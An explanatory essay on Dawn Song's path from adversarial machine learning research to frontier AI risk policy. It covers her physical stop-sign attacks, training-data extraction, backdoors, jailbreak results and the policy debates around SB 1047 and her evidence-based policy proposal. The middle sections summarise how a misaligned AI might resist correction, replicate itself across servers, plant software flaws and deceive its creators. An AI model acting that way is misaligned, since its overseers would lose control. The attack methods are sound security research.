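# Dawn Song's move from machine learning security to frontier AI risk policy

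## Song's research on attacks against machine learning

Dawn Song is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-director of its Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence (Berkeley RDI). Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that made her a senior fellow in 2025, says in its profile *Dawn Song* that her honours include an award for being the most cited scholar in computer security, her field. In 2019 and 2020 she warned publicly about people who fool machine learning models or steal data from them. Since 2023 she has also signed warnings that AI could cause human extinction, helped write a proposal for AI policy, and measured how well AI agents attack and defend software. This later work may reflect a change of mind, an old concern applied to stronger systems, or some of both.

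Song described how she came to the subject in *Dawn Song*, a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. She studied physics at Tsinghua University, switched to computer science after a year of doctoral work at Cornell, and then worked on the security of networks, software, the web and mobile phones. She moved towards machine learning because she wanted to build intelligent machines, which she then considered the purpose of her life. She focused on program synthesis, teaching computers to write code, and on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data.

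### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Take a classifier f, an image x whose correct label is y, and a change δ to the image. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change (for instance, the largest change to any single pixel) and ε is the largest size allowed. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer y* and so needs f(x + δ) = y*. Finding δ is much like training the model. Training adjusts the model's internal weights until its answers match the correct labels, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels until the answer is y*.

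How easily the attacker can do this depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they know and what they can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can calculate which pixels to change. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs, but this can still work. Song said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that her students and collaborators had queried Google Translate, trained an imitation of it on the answers, and searched the imitation for adversarial examples. Some of these also worked on Google Translate itself. In one case, changing "six" to "seven" in an English sentence about a temperature of six degrees Fahrenheit produced a German translation that gave 21 degrees Celsius.

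Most early attacks altered digital images. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, including Song, studied whether an attack could work on a physical road sign, when a camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles and the attacker can alter the sign but not the background. Working in the white-box setting, they searched for a single pattern that would fool the classifier across many photographs of the same sign, some real and some synthetically varied. They confined the pattern to chosen areas of the sign and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. They then printed the result, either as a poster covering a whole stop sign or as black and white stickers that resembled graffiti.

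For the laboratory test, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labeled the clean sign correctly from the same position and gave the altered sign the label the attacker had chosen. For the drive-by test, they mounted a smartphone in a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove past at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. They attacked two classifiers of their own, one trained on American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs added.

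| Classifier | Alteration to the stop sign | Attacker's target | Laboratory success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Poster | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| American signs | Stickers, abstract pattern | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| American signs | Stickers, graffiti lettering | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | No figure given |
| German signs | Stickers, abstract pattern | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

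These figures come from tests on images that Eykholt and colleagues had cropped neatly around the sign by hand. When they cropped more loosely, the abstract stickers produced the intended wrong answer in 70% of cases on the first classifier and 60% on the second, although both classifiers still misread the sign in some way at least 90% of the time. A self-driving car also needs an object detector to find the sign before a classifier can read it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, cited several studies in which altered road signs posed no danger to the detectors of the day, but noted that other attacks on detectors did work. Eykholt's team reported that an improved version of their method could fool a detector.

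Fridman asked Song whether anyone could mount such an attack on a real car on the highway. She said she was "100% confident" that it was possible, but that whether anyone would do it was a separate question. He objected that Elon Musk had told him it was not a problem for Tesla, and that an attacker would have to control many things at once. She replied that cars had already made wrong decisions with no attacker present. Those errors are good evidence that the vision systems were fragile, but weaker evidence that an outsider could steer a car at will. Song herself recommended combining several kinds of sensor to make an attack harder.

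### Memorised training data

An attacker may also want to extract what a model has learned. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), including Song as the senior academic author, showed that language models can store private details from their training text and reveal them in response to the right prompts. In a first experiment, they added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news, then trained a small model on the text to predict the next character. Given the sentence's opening words and the first few digits, the model completed the number.

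To measure this, the team inserted random secrets, which they called canaries, into the training data. They then ranked the true canary against every other secret of the same format, by how likely the trained model found each one:

exposure = log₂(number of candidate secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

Suppose the secret is a nine-digit number, with a billion candidates. If the secret ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is about 20 bits. Chance alone would put it, on average, in the middle of the list, where the exposure is 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

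Carlini and colleagues found that they could extract secrets with high exposure. With about a billion candidates, extraction always worked when their estimate of exposure was above 33 and never worked when it was below 31. (The estimate can exceed 30 because it comes from a fitted curve.) They also searched models trained on the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company, for ten credit card and social security numbers that nobody had planted, and recovered three. Their search followed the most likely digits first and took hours, whereas trying every possible card number would have taken an estimated 4,100 years on one graphics processor.

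The usual remedies for overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely, made no difference because memorisation began early in training, well before any overfitting. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise during training, did work. It reduced exposure from 31 to below 4, but made training much slower and predictions somewhat worse. Google also used the test on Smart Compose, its tool for completing sentences in emails. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for anyone to extract it.

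Researchers still use this part of Song's work. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies the exposure measure to models that predict people's movements and credits it with influencing audits of commercial systems. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same formula to test for memorisation in language models after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task.

### Her public warnings, 2019 to 2023

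Song presented both experiments to a business audience at EmTech Digital, a San Francisco conference, in March 2019. MIT Technology Review's *How malevolent machine learning could derail AI* (2019) reports that she described stop signs that a car would read as speed limits and email models that leaked credit card numbers, and warned that attackers could target almost any system built on machine learning. "It's a big problem," she said. The article's subheading extends the warning to defence systems. The article doesn't mention extinction or a loss of human control over AI, but it is a short summary, so this is only weak evidence that she left them out.

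The 2020 interview is better evidence because it runs to more than two hours. Fridman asked which vulnerability worried her most, and she chose attacks on people through phishing, deepfakes and fake news that manipulate opinion. She pointed out that engineers can patch machines but not people. She also described backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a few doctored examples to the training data. In her team's version, a face recognition system learned to identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as the same person. She said attackers were winning and most defences were patchwork.

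In the interview, Song spoke of artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a human) as something to work towards, and called program synthesis the "perfect playground" for it. When Fridman raised the prospect of an AI arms race between the United States and China, she replied that science has no borders. Neither of them mentioned extinction or loss of control. Because Fridman never asked whether advanced AI might escape human control, the interview shows what Song named as her chief worry in 2020, but not how she would have answered that question.

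By December 2023, Song was explicitly discussing AI safety. In *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings* (Song, 2023), a short talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, she argued that attackers always follow new technology and sometimes lead it. She said that they have more to gain from attacking AI as it controls more systems, and that their misuse of it does more damage as it becomes more capable. Researchers had found a great many attacks, she said, but progress on defences had been "extremely slow" and no effective general defence existed. She also said that a few malicious examples in fine-tuning could completely break a language model's training to refuse harmful requests.

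Most of this repeated her argument from 2019 and 2020, with higher stakes. The danger still came from a person attacking or misusing the system. She did not mention extinction here either, although she had signed a statement about it that year. She turned to the model's own behavior only at the end, when she was running out of time, and described work on using a model's internal activity to tell whether it is being honest.

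Her main evidence in the talk was *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study she had co-written. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness, using both ordinary prompts and prompts designed to mislead. GPT-4 usually did better on the standard tests, but it was more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. This was possibly because it followed instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. Carefully designed jailbreaks raised the probability of toxic output from both models from under 32% to almost 100%. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at resisting some attacks, such as human-written adversarial texts. The results support the claim that an improvement in ability can open a new route for an attacker, but not the broader claim that stronger models are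 less safe.

Wang and colleagues tested model versions from March 2023, so their results don't measure the models of 2026. But Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) describes AI companies putting more effort into the security of agents. It mentions automated red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, and guardrails that check a model while it runs. Companies that still need both are managing the risk of attack but have not removed it.

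### Companies and commercial interests

Song has a financial interest in this market. In 2018 she was chief executive of Oasis Labs, which announced that it had raised $45 million for a blockchain platform meant to let people control their data. She later founded Virtue AI, which sells security and compliance tools for AI, with Bo Li, Carlos Guestrin and Sanmi Koyejo. Li and Koyejo had also worked on *DecodingTrust*. Virtue AI announced that it had raised $30 million, and Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025) reports that its customers included several frontier labs, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

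Song, Li and Koyejo joined Meta in June 2026, according to Axios. *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone* (Chow, 2026) gives Song's title there as AI research vice president. The deal was short-lived, and on 2 October *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned".

*Virtue AI*, a page by Lightspeed, one of the company's investors, dates Virtue AI's founding to 2024 and lists Song as a board director. Her warnings of 2019, 2020 and 2023 therefore came before she had a company selling protection against attacks on AI, though she already stood to benefit from concern about privacy through Oasis Labs. Her 2024 policy proposal and later research on AI agents came in the year Virtue AI was founded or afterward.

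## The warnings she signed about catastrophic AI risk

In May 2023 Song signed a one-sentence statement about the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Over the next few years she signed several more warnings about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm to a whole society or to humanity. These warnings partly repeat her earlier concern about people attacking or misusing AI, but they also describe a danger she did not raise in her 2020 interview, that AI systems could escape human control.

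### The extinction statement

Song signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as other risks of that kind. Her name appears near the top of the list of signatories. The list also includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center, a non-profit, confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

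The organisers kept the text short on purpose. In their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and said they wanted to "open up discussion".

Anyone who signs the statement accepts that AI could cause human extinction, that people can reduce the risk, and that doing so should be a global priority. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the chance at 1% over a century could sign it, as could someone who expects disaster within ten years. It also proposes no policy, so one signatory might want a licensing law and another only more research. It doesn't specify a cause either, and its wording covers both a terrorist using AI to design a pandemic virus and an AI system that nobody could switch off. Song could therefore have signed without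 changing her view that the main danger came from human attackers.

Critics often object that such warnings distract from the harm AI already does. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, answered in the press release that governments and companies should confront a possible threat to human existence while also dealing with misuse and misinformation. He pointed out that the public had paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19. The comparison is limited because epidemiologists could learn from earlier pandemics that had killed millions of people, while nobody has a comparable record for extinction caused by AI.

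### The argument about loss of control

Song committed herself to much more in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024). It came out as a preprint in October 2023 and in *Science* the following May. Song is the fourth of its 25 authors. That doesn't show how much of it she wrote, but as a co-author she takes responsibility for its argument as well as its conclusion.

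The authors start from the speed of progress. By their figures, spending on training the leading models was tripling every year, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training methods 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplying the three gives

3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5

so the effective computing power behind the leading models would grow about tenfold a year if all three trends held. Computing power is not the same thing as ability, and the authors admit that they don't know how long the missing abilities will take to develop. They still think people must take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans in many critical areas within this decade or the next.

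The paper then warns that companies are building AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and that such a system could end up with a harmful goal because a malicious person put it there or because a well-meaning developer made a mistake. Developers train a system by rewarding it, but the reward usually fails to capture everything they want, so the system may learn to earn the reward without doing what they intended. Training data also can't cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may behave badly in a new one.

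A capable system with a harmful goal might resist correction. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers as computer worms do, or plant security flaws in software and exploit them later. People might also hand over control willingly, because a company or an army that checked every AI decision would fall behind rivals that did not. The researchers warn that humanity could irreversibly lose control and that this could lead to human extinction.

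Worms and software flaws are familiar subjects in Song's field, but in her earlier experiments with stop signs and leaked data, a person was attacking the AI system. By October 2023, she and her co-authors were warning about attacks by AI systems themselves as well as by people. Her talk for FAR.AI that December was still almost entirely about people who attack or misuse AI.

The least certain step in the argument is from a system with a bad goal to one that humans cannot stop. The authors concede that the AI of the time had limited autonomy, and that some of the failures they feared had appeared only in theory or in laboratory experiments. They argue for acting anyway because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They give no calculation for this, and a reader who thought loss of control very unlikely, or strict regulation very expensive, could disagree.

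They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They wanted governments to require developers of frontier AI to register key information about their models and report incidents. They also wanted outside auditors to have access from the start of a model's development.

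Developers would also have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The company would have to show that its model was safe, rather than a regulator having to show that it was dangerous. Bengio and colleagues defended this on the grounds that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. They wanted governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Because experts disagree about how quickly AI will advance, the strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and relax if progress slowed.

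The paper also answers the objection that attention to future risks distracts from present harms. It argues that "this is not a question of either/or," because present and future risks often have similar mechanisms and solutions. This is a good answer for incident reports and outside audits, which could also expose discrimination or leaks of private data, but a weaker one for money and legislators' time, which are limited.

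### Oxford and Beijing

In the same month as the preprint, Song took part in the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings where Chinese, Western and other scientists agree on joint statements. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened it at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* lists cooperation to prevent the worst outcomes from AI, including human extinction, as one purpose. CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, released the result in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), just before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. The participants called for coordinated research and governance to stop "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from endangering humanity.

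They became more specific in Beijing in March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, Song and the other signatories proposed red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that an AI system must never have or show. The list, which they described as incomplete, covered five:

- copying or improving itself, or creating equally able systems, without explicit human approval and help
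- acting to increase its own power unduly
- substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks
- deceiving its creators

An AI system might replicate itself, seek power or deceive people without any human attacker. Weapons and cyberattacks are closer to Song's earlier concerns. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are imprecise. A company can't test whether its model gives substantial help to a weapons designer until someone decides how much help counts as substantial and what baseline to compare it with.

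The scientists then presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. According to IDAIS, the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The organisers did not name the officials or report any commitment from them.

### Venice

The third meeting took place in Venice in September 2024, sixteen days before Song and her co-authors published their own proposal on evidence and AI policy. IDAIS has given conflicting accounts of whether Song signed the Venice statement. Its page on FAR.AI's website lists her as a signatory at Oxford, Beijing and Venice, but its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists her only at Oxford and Beijing. The two Venice lists differ only in that the second omits Song and Ya-Qin Zhang. Since Zhang was one of the meeting's conveners, the shorter list is probably incomplete, and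 Song probably signed.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals for how governments could enforce the Beijing red lines.

Under the plan for emergency preparedness, an authority in each country would register models and collect incident reports. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on contingency plans and on the warning signs that would trigger a response. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who took part, explained the need for the plan to Meaghan Tobin of the New York Times by asking "who are you going to call?" if models began to improve themselves six months from now.

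The safety assurance framework would depend on early-warning thresholds, set at levels of ability that suggest a model is close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case before deployment, and independent auditors would check it. Governments could also require outside experts to approve the case before any further training. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic shutdown if someone ran the model under conditions that the safety case didn't cover.

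The signatories wanted a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that a system is safe, but they also wrote that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist. Read strictly, the plan would bar developers from deploying any model above the threshold until that science arrived. Some signatories may have wanted this, but it is not explicit in the text.

The scientists' remaining proposal was research into ways of verifying safety claims without exposing trade secrets, for instance through independent audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. Countries will hesitate to restrain their own companies if they can't tell whether their rivals are doing the same. The statement calls for funding equal to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*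 sets the target at a third, the same share that Bengio and colleagues had demanded.

Futurism, a technology news site, complained that the Venice statement was clear about what to do but "relatively vague" about what the risks were and how they might arise. The criticism is fair, but it applies less to Song and the other signatories who had co-written *Managing extreme AI risks*. That paper describes in some detail how a disaster could happen.

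### What the dialogues achieved

Zhang made the strongest claim of influence. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for their policies. Zhang is well placed to know, but helped found the dialogues and named no particular law or regulation.

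Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, compared the meetings to the Pugwash conferences. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began discussing nuclear weapons at those conferences in 1957, and Gardels said they influenced several arms control treaties. He did not cite a similar agreement on AI.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who did not take part, was less hopeful. He told Tobin that the United States and China each feared that slowing down for safety would let the other "zoom ahead". The scientists' research on verification could reduce this fear, but only if both governments first agreed to let others check their work. Tobin also noted that governments' own summits in Britain and Seoul had not set specific policy goals.

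### Later warnings and the Singapore Consensus

IDAIS met again in Shanghai in July 2025. The signatories argued that some AI systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. This answered the complaint that fears about loss of control lacked evidence, although a system that evades a safety measure in one case is still far from one that humans can't stop. IDAIS lists 32 signatories, and Song is not among them. She may not have attended, so this doesn't mean she disagreed.

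She did sign a similar appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which its organisers launched at the United Nations that September. More than 200 prominent people had signed by the launch, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 but, unlike the Beijing signatories, endorsed no particular ones. The organisers suggested examples, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but left the choice to scientists and diplomats. This made the appeal easier to sign but gave governments less to act on.

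Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the United Nations had brought together its 193 member states for a first session of talks on AI governance. The US-China divide in its title is the obstacle Sheehan described two years earlier.

Song has also helped set research priorities. Singapore's government organised a meeting of scientists, companies and officials in April 2025 that led to the first Singapore Consensus, and Song served on its planning committee. She was one of 14 members of the steering committee for the next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The writers describe it as a companion to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence chaired by Bengio, and stress that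 it is "not a policy document".

The 2026 edition covers both human attackers and loss of control. Its contributors want research on defending software against AI-assisted attacks, and on testing models that can tell when they are being tested. They added an area of work, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also judged that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, so research would achieve little without stronger incentives to use it. A companion report on AI agents, models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, recommends giving each agent no more access than it needs, a rule security engineers have long applied to ordinary software.

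The IDAIS scientists also warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The announcement names four of the signatories, and Song is not one of them.

Song's signatures show which claims she was willing to endorse, but not when or why she came to accept them. Other participants have explained themselves publicly. Bengio told Tobin that scientists felt obliged to help contain what their research had released, and the Global Call's website carries comments from eight signatories. Neither source includes an explanation from Song, and none of the joint statements describes a change in her views.

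## Her proposal for evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill meant to address some of the concerns behind these warnings. The researchers Song had worked with disagreed about it. Five days before the governor vetoed it, she and 16 colleagues published a proposal on how much evidence AI policy needs.

### The dispute over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, set safety duties for developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, the version legislators were considering in early August 2024 required a developer to determine that a model was safe before starting to train it, and in some cases to build in a way to shut it down (CalChamber, 2024). The Chamber complained that developers would be liable for failing to foresee how other people might misuse their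 models.

In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), three AI researchers and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported the bill, calling it "remarkably light-touch". They stressed that companies would not need a licence, would assess their own risks, and would not be strictly liable if a catastrophe happened. They also praised its protection for employees who report dangers.

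Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), they argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models. AI researchers who criticized the bill included Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Stanford's Fei-Fei Li, Fortune (2024) reported. Li wrote that it would damage academic research and open-source development, in which developers publish models for others to use and modify. In a letter, House Science Committee Democrats objected that the standards and tests needed to implement the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". Anthropic cautiously supported the bill after legislators amended it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

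Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports his complaint that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a risky setting. He said he would work with Li and others on a scientific analysis of frontier models.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley colleague who co-wrote the proposal with Song, was the first of 228 people to sign an *Open Letter* asking for a veto of SB 1047. The signatories wanted AI regulation "grounded in evidence", and the proposal uses similar language. Song signed neither this letter nor the professors' letter in favour of the bill. When she discussed the bill that autumn, she cited it only as an example of disagreement among researchers. None of this shows whether she wanted a veto. She had written about extreme risks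 with Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who supported the bill, and she wrote the proposal with Li and Stoica, who opposed it.

### What the proposal recommends

Song and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford led the group that published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* on 24 September 2024. They argued that researchers did not agree on which AI risks mattered most, when those risks might appear or who should deal with them. They therefore wanted any "highly committal" policy to be held to a high standard of evidence about risk. They warned that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. Newsom was still deciding on SB 1047, so a reader could easily have taken this as an argument for a veto, although the group did not ask for one.

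They set five priorities. The first was to understand a broad range of risks, from discrimination and scams to biological weapons and extreme risks, by measuring marginal risk. This is the risk that an AI model adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already allow:

marginal risk = risk with the AI model − risk with existing tools

In an invented example, fraudsters who use only search engines and email cheat 200 of every 10,000 people they contact. When an AI model writes their messages, they cheat 260. The marginal risk is 260 − 200 = 60 victims per 10,000. Someone who blamed the model for all 260 would be including 200 who would have been cheated anyway. If banks introduced a check that stopped half of all the frauds, the totals would fall to 100 and 130, and the marginal risk would fall to 30, even though the model hadn't changed.

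How much risk a new AI model adds depends on the baseline. If last year's models already allowed fraudsters to cheat 250 people, a new model that raises the number to 260 adds only 10. A company could release a series of models that each added little while fraud kept growing. Bommasani and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing AI with older technologies.

Marginal risk is a less useful measure for loss of control. A search engine can't pursue a goal or resist being switched off, so the baseline risk is close to zero and almost all of the risk is marginal. Researchers still have to estimate that risk without any past cases.

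The second priority was transparency. Song and her co-authors wrote that transparency requirements for advanced models would help researchers analyse risks, and that a registry of capable models "might improve transparency". They wanted more study of what developers should report and to whom, and better criteria for deciding which models to cover. The European Union's AI Act and a US executive order set thresholds based on the computing power used in training, but Song and her co-authors saw "no solid evidence" for those particular thresholds.

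The third was to set up an early warning system "as soon as possible". Developers and researchers would test models for dangerous abilities before release and collect reports of real misuse afterwards. The fourth was to design safer AI and strengthen society's defences, for example by making computer systems harder to attack. The fifth was to reduce the divisions between researchers who wanted strong regulation against extreme risks and those who wanted none.

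The authors' most distinctive idea is a blueprint that matches conditions to policy responses. A condition might be a particular ability in a model or a harm that someone has demonstrated. People who disagree about how likely it is that AI will help a novice make a biological weapon might still agree on what to do if a test shows that it can. To get there, the authors proposed a series of meetings and four milestones:

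- a classification of the ways AI could cause harm
- research on the marginal risk of each
- a classification of possible policies
- the blueprint itself

In her short October 2024 talk *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*, published by FAR.AI, Song connected this programme to her earlier warnings. She began with the presence of attackers, then recalled that "many of us have signed" the extinction statement. She concluded that people needed to reduce the risks while fostering innovation. She counted about 120 AI bills in Congress and 600 in the states, and warned that "ad-hoc regulation" could even mean a "lost opportunity to avert disastrous outcomes".

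Song asked for evidence because she thought poorly designed rules might make a disaster harder to prevent, not because she doubted that one could happen. The argument is plausible, since a bad law can use up political support for a better one, but she gave no example in the talk.

### How much evidence is enough

The proposal does not define "highly committal" or a "high" standard, which makes its central claim difficult to apply. A simple cost-benefit test helps. Let p be the probability of a harm, H its cost, r the fraction of that harm a rule would prevent, and C the cost of the rule. The rule is worthwhile if

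p × H × r > C, or p > C / (H × r)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm would cost $1 trillion and the rule would prevent a tenth of it. A rule costing $1 billion is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 1%, whereas a rule costing $20 billion needs a probability above 20%. This supports the view of Song and her co-authors that a more expensive rule needs stronger evidence of risk. But if the harm would cost $10 trillion, the $20 billion rule is worthwhile at any probability above 2%. The right standard therefore also depends on how bad the harm would be, and extinction would be irreversible, unlike a mistaken law, which legislators can repeal. Song and her co-authors did not adjust their standard for the severity of the harm.

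The test also assumes that somebody can estimate p, which requires evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence can delay the rules that would produce it. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for instance, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a good record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful flights before it exploded.

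Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that process rules requiring companies to document and report what they are doing are more useful the less anyone knows about a risk.

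"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one. The paper points out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more research to delay regulation.

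Much of this was already in the 2024 proposal, in which Song and her co-authors wanted transparency, incident reports and early warning. In her October talk, Song said that voluntary disclosure was "not sufficient" and that regulation should standardise it. She and her co-authors applied the high standard only to highly committal policy. If reporting rules are not highly committal, the two groups agree on most of them.

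Song's group and Casper and colleagues disagree about how soon governments should act. Song's group wanted rigorous studies before governments decided which models to regulate. Casper and colleagues replied that a registration rule that covers too many models mainly creates some unnecessary paperwork. They are right about a simple register, but that doesn't settle the argument over a bill like SB 1047, which combined a mostly procedural requirement to assess risks with penalties and a shutdown requirement that could have limited what companies built.

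Casper and colleagues also criticised the authors' disclosures. Five of the 17, including Li and Stoica, had ties to companies that regulation might affect, but the proposal listed only their universities. Song was not among the five, but she and another co-author, Sanmi Koyejo, were founders of Virtue AI. Stricter rules could have brought the company customers for its compliance tools, so Song's commercial interest did not clearly favour delay. When the group published again in 2025, it disclosed Song's and Koyejo's roles at Virtue AI.

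The second publication was an article in *Science* by Song and 19 co-authors. It mainly argued that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. Bommasani explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that the aim was to "avoid being paralyzed" by a lack of good evidence. The article called for companies to disclose more about how they reduce risks, governments to encourage outside testing before release, and the law to protect independent researchers who test models in good faith. Bommasani also acknowledged that people had used the demand for evidence to obstruct regulation in the past. This acknowledgment brought the group much closer to the position of Casper and colleagues, who had thanked both Song and Bommasani for discussions.

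### Whether it fits with the red lines

Six months before the proposal, Song signed the IDAIS red lines in Beijing. One purpose of the proposal's early warning system is to prevent "the crossing of predefined red lines".

Marginal risk could help make some of the red lines precise. For the line on weapons of mass destruction, a comparison with search engines would provide the missing baseline, but it would not settle how much help counts as substantial. The blueprint also resembles the automatic rules that Song and her co-authors had proposed in *Managing extreme AI risks*. Governments could therefore agree on a red line in advance and act only when tests showed that a model was approaching it.

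The two approaches conflict when the tests are inconclusive. The Venice plan, which Song probably signed, would block deployment of a model near a red line unless its developer showed that it was safe. The 2024 proposal would delay a highly committal law until its supporters showed that the risk was real. A ban on self-replicating AI would be an extremely committal policy, and the evidence for that danger was limited in 2024.

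Song could consistently hold both views if she thought that legislators should need strong evidence to pass a safety law, and that the law could then require developers to prove their models safe. But she would have to accept that governments might not pass the law in time. Neither the proposal nor her October talk addresses this risk.

### From the proposal to California law

It is hard to check whether the milestones have been met because Song and her co-authors did not define what would count as completing them. Casper and colleagues called them "unworkably vague" and said that existing work arguably met them already. For example, the AI Risk Repository, a public database, had classified AI risks before the proposal came out. Song and others have since studied marginal risk in cybersecurity. Progress has been least visible on the blueprint. In July 2025 Song, Bommasani and their co-authors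 still described plans that match evidence to policy responses as a subject for future work.

The proposal's ideas could reach state policy more directly. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote its final document, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Song was one of five senior advisers. The draft's reviewers included Bengio, who had supported the bill, and Stoica, who had opposed it.

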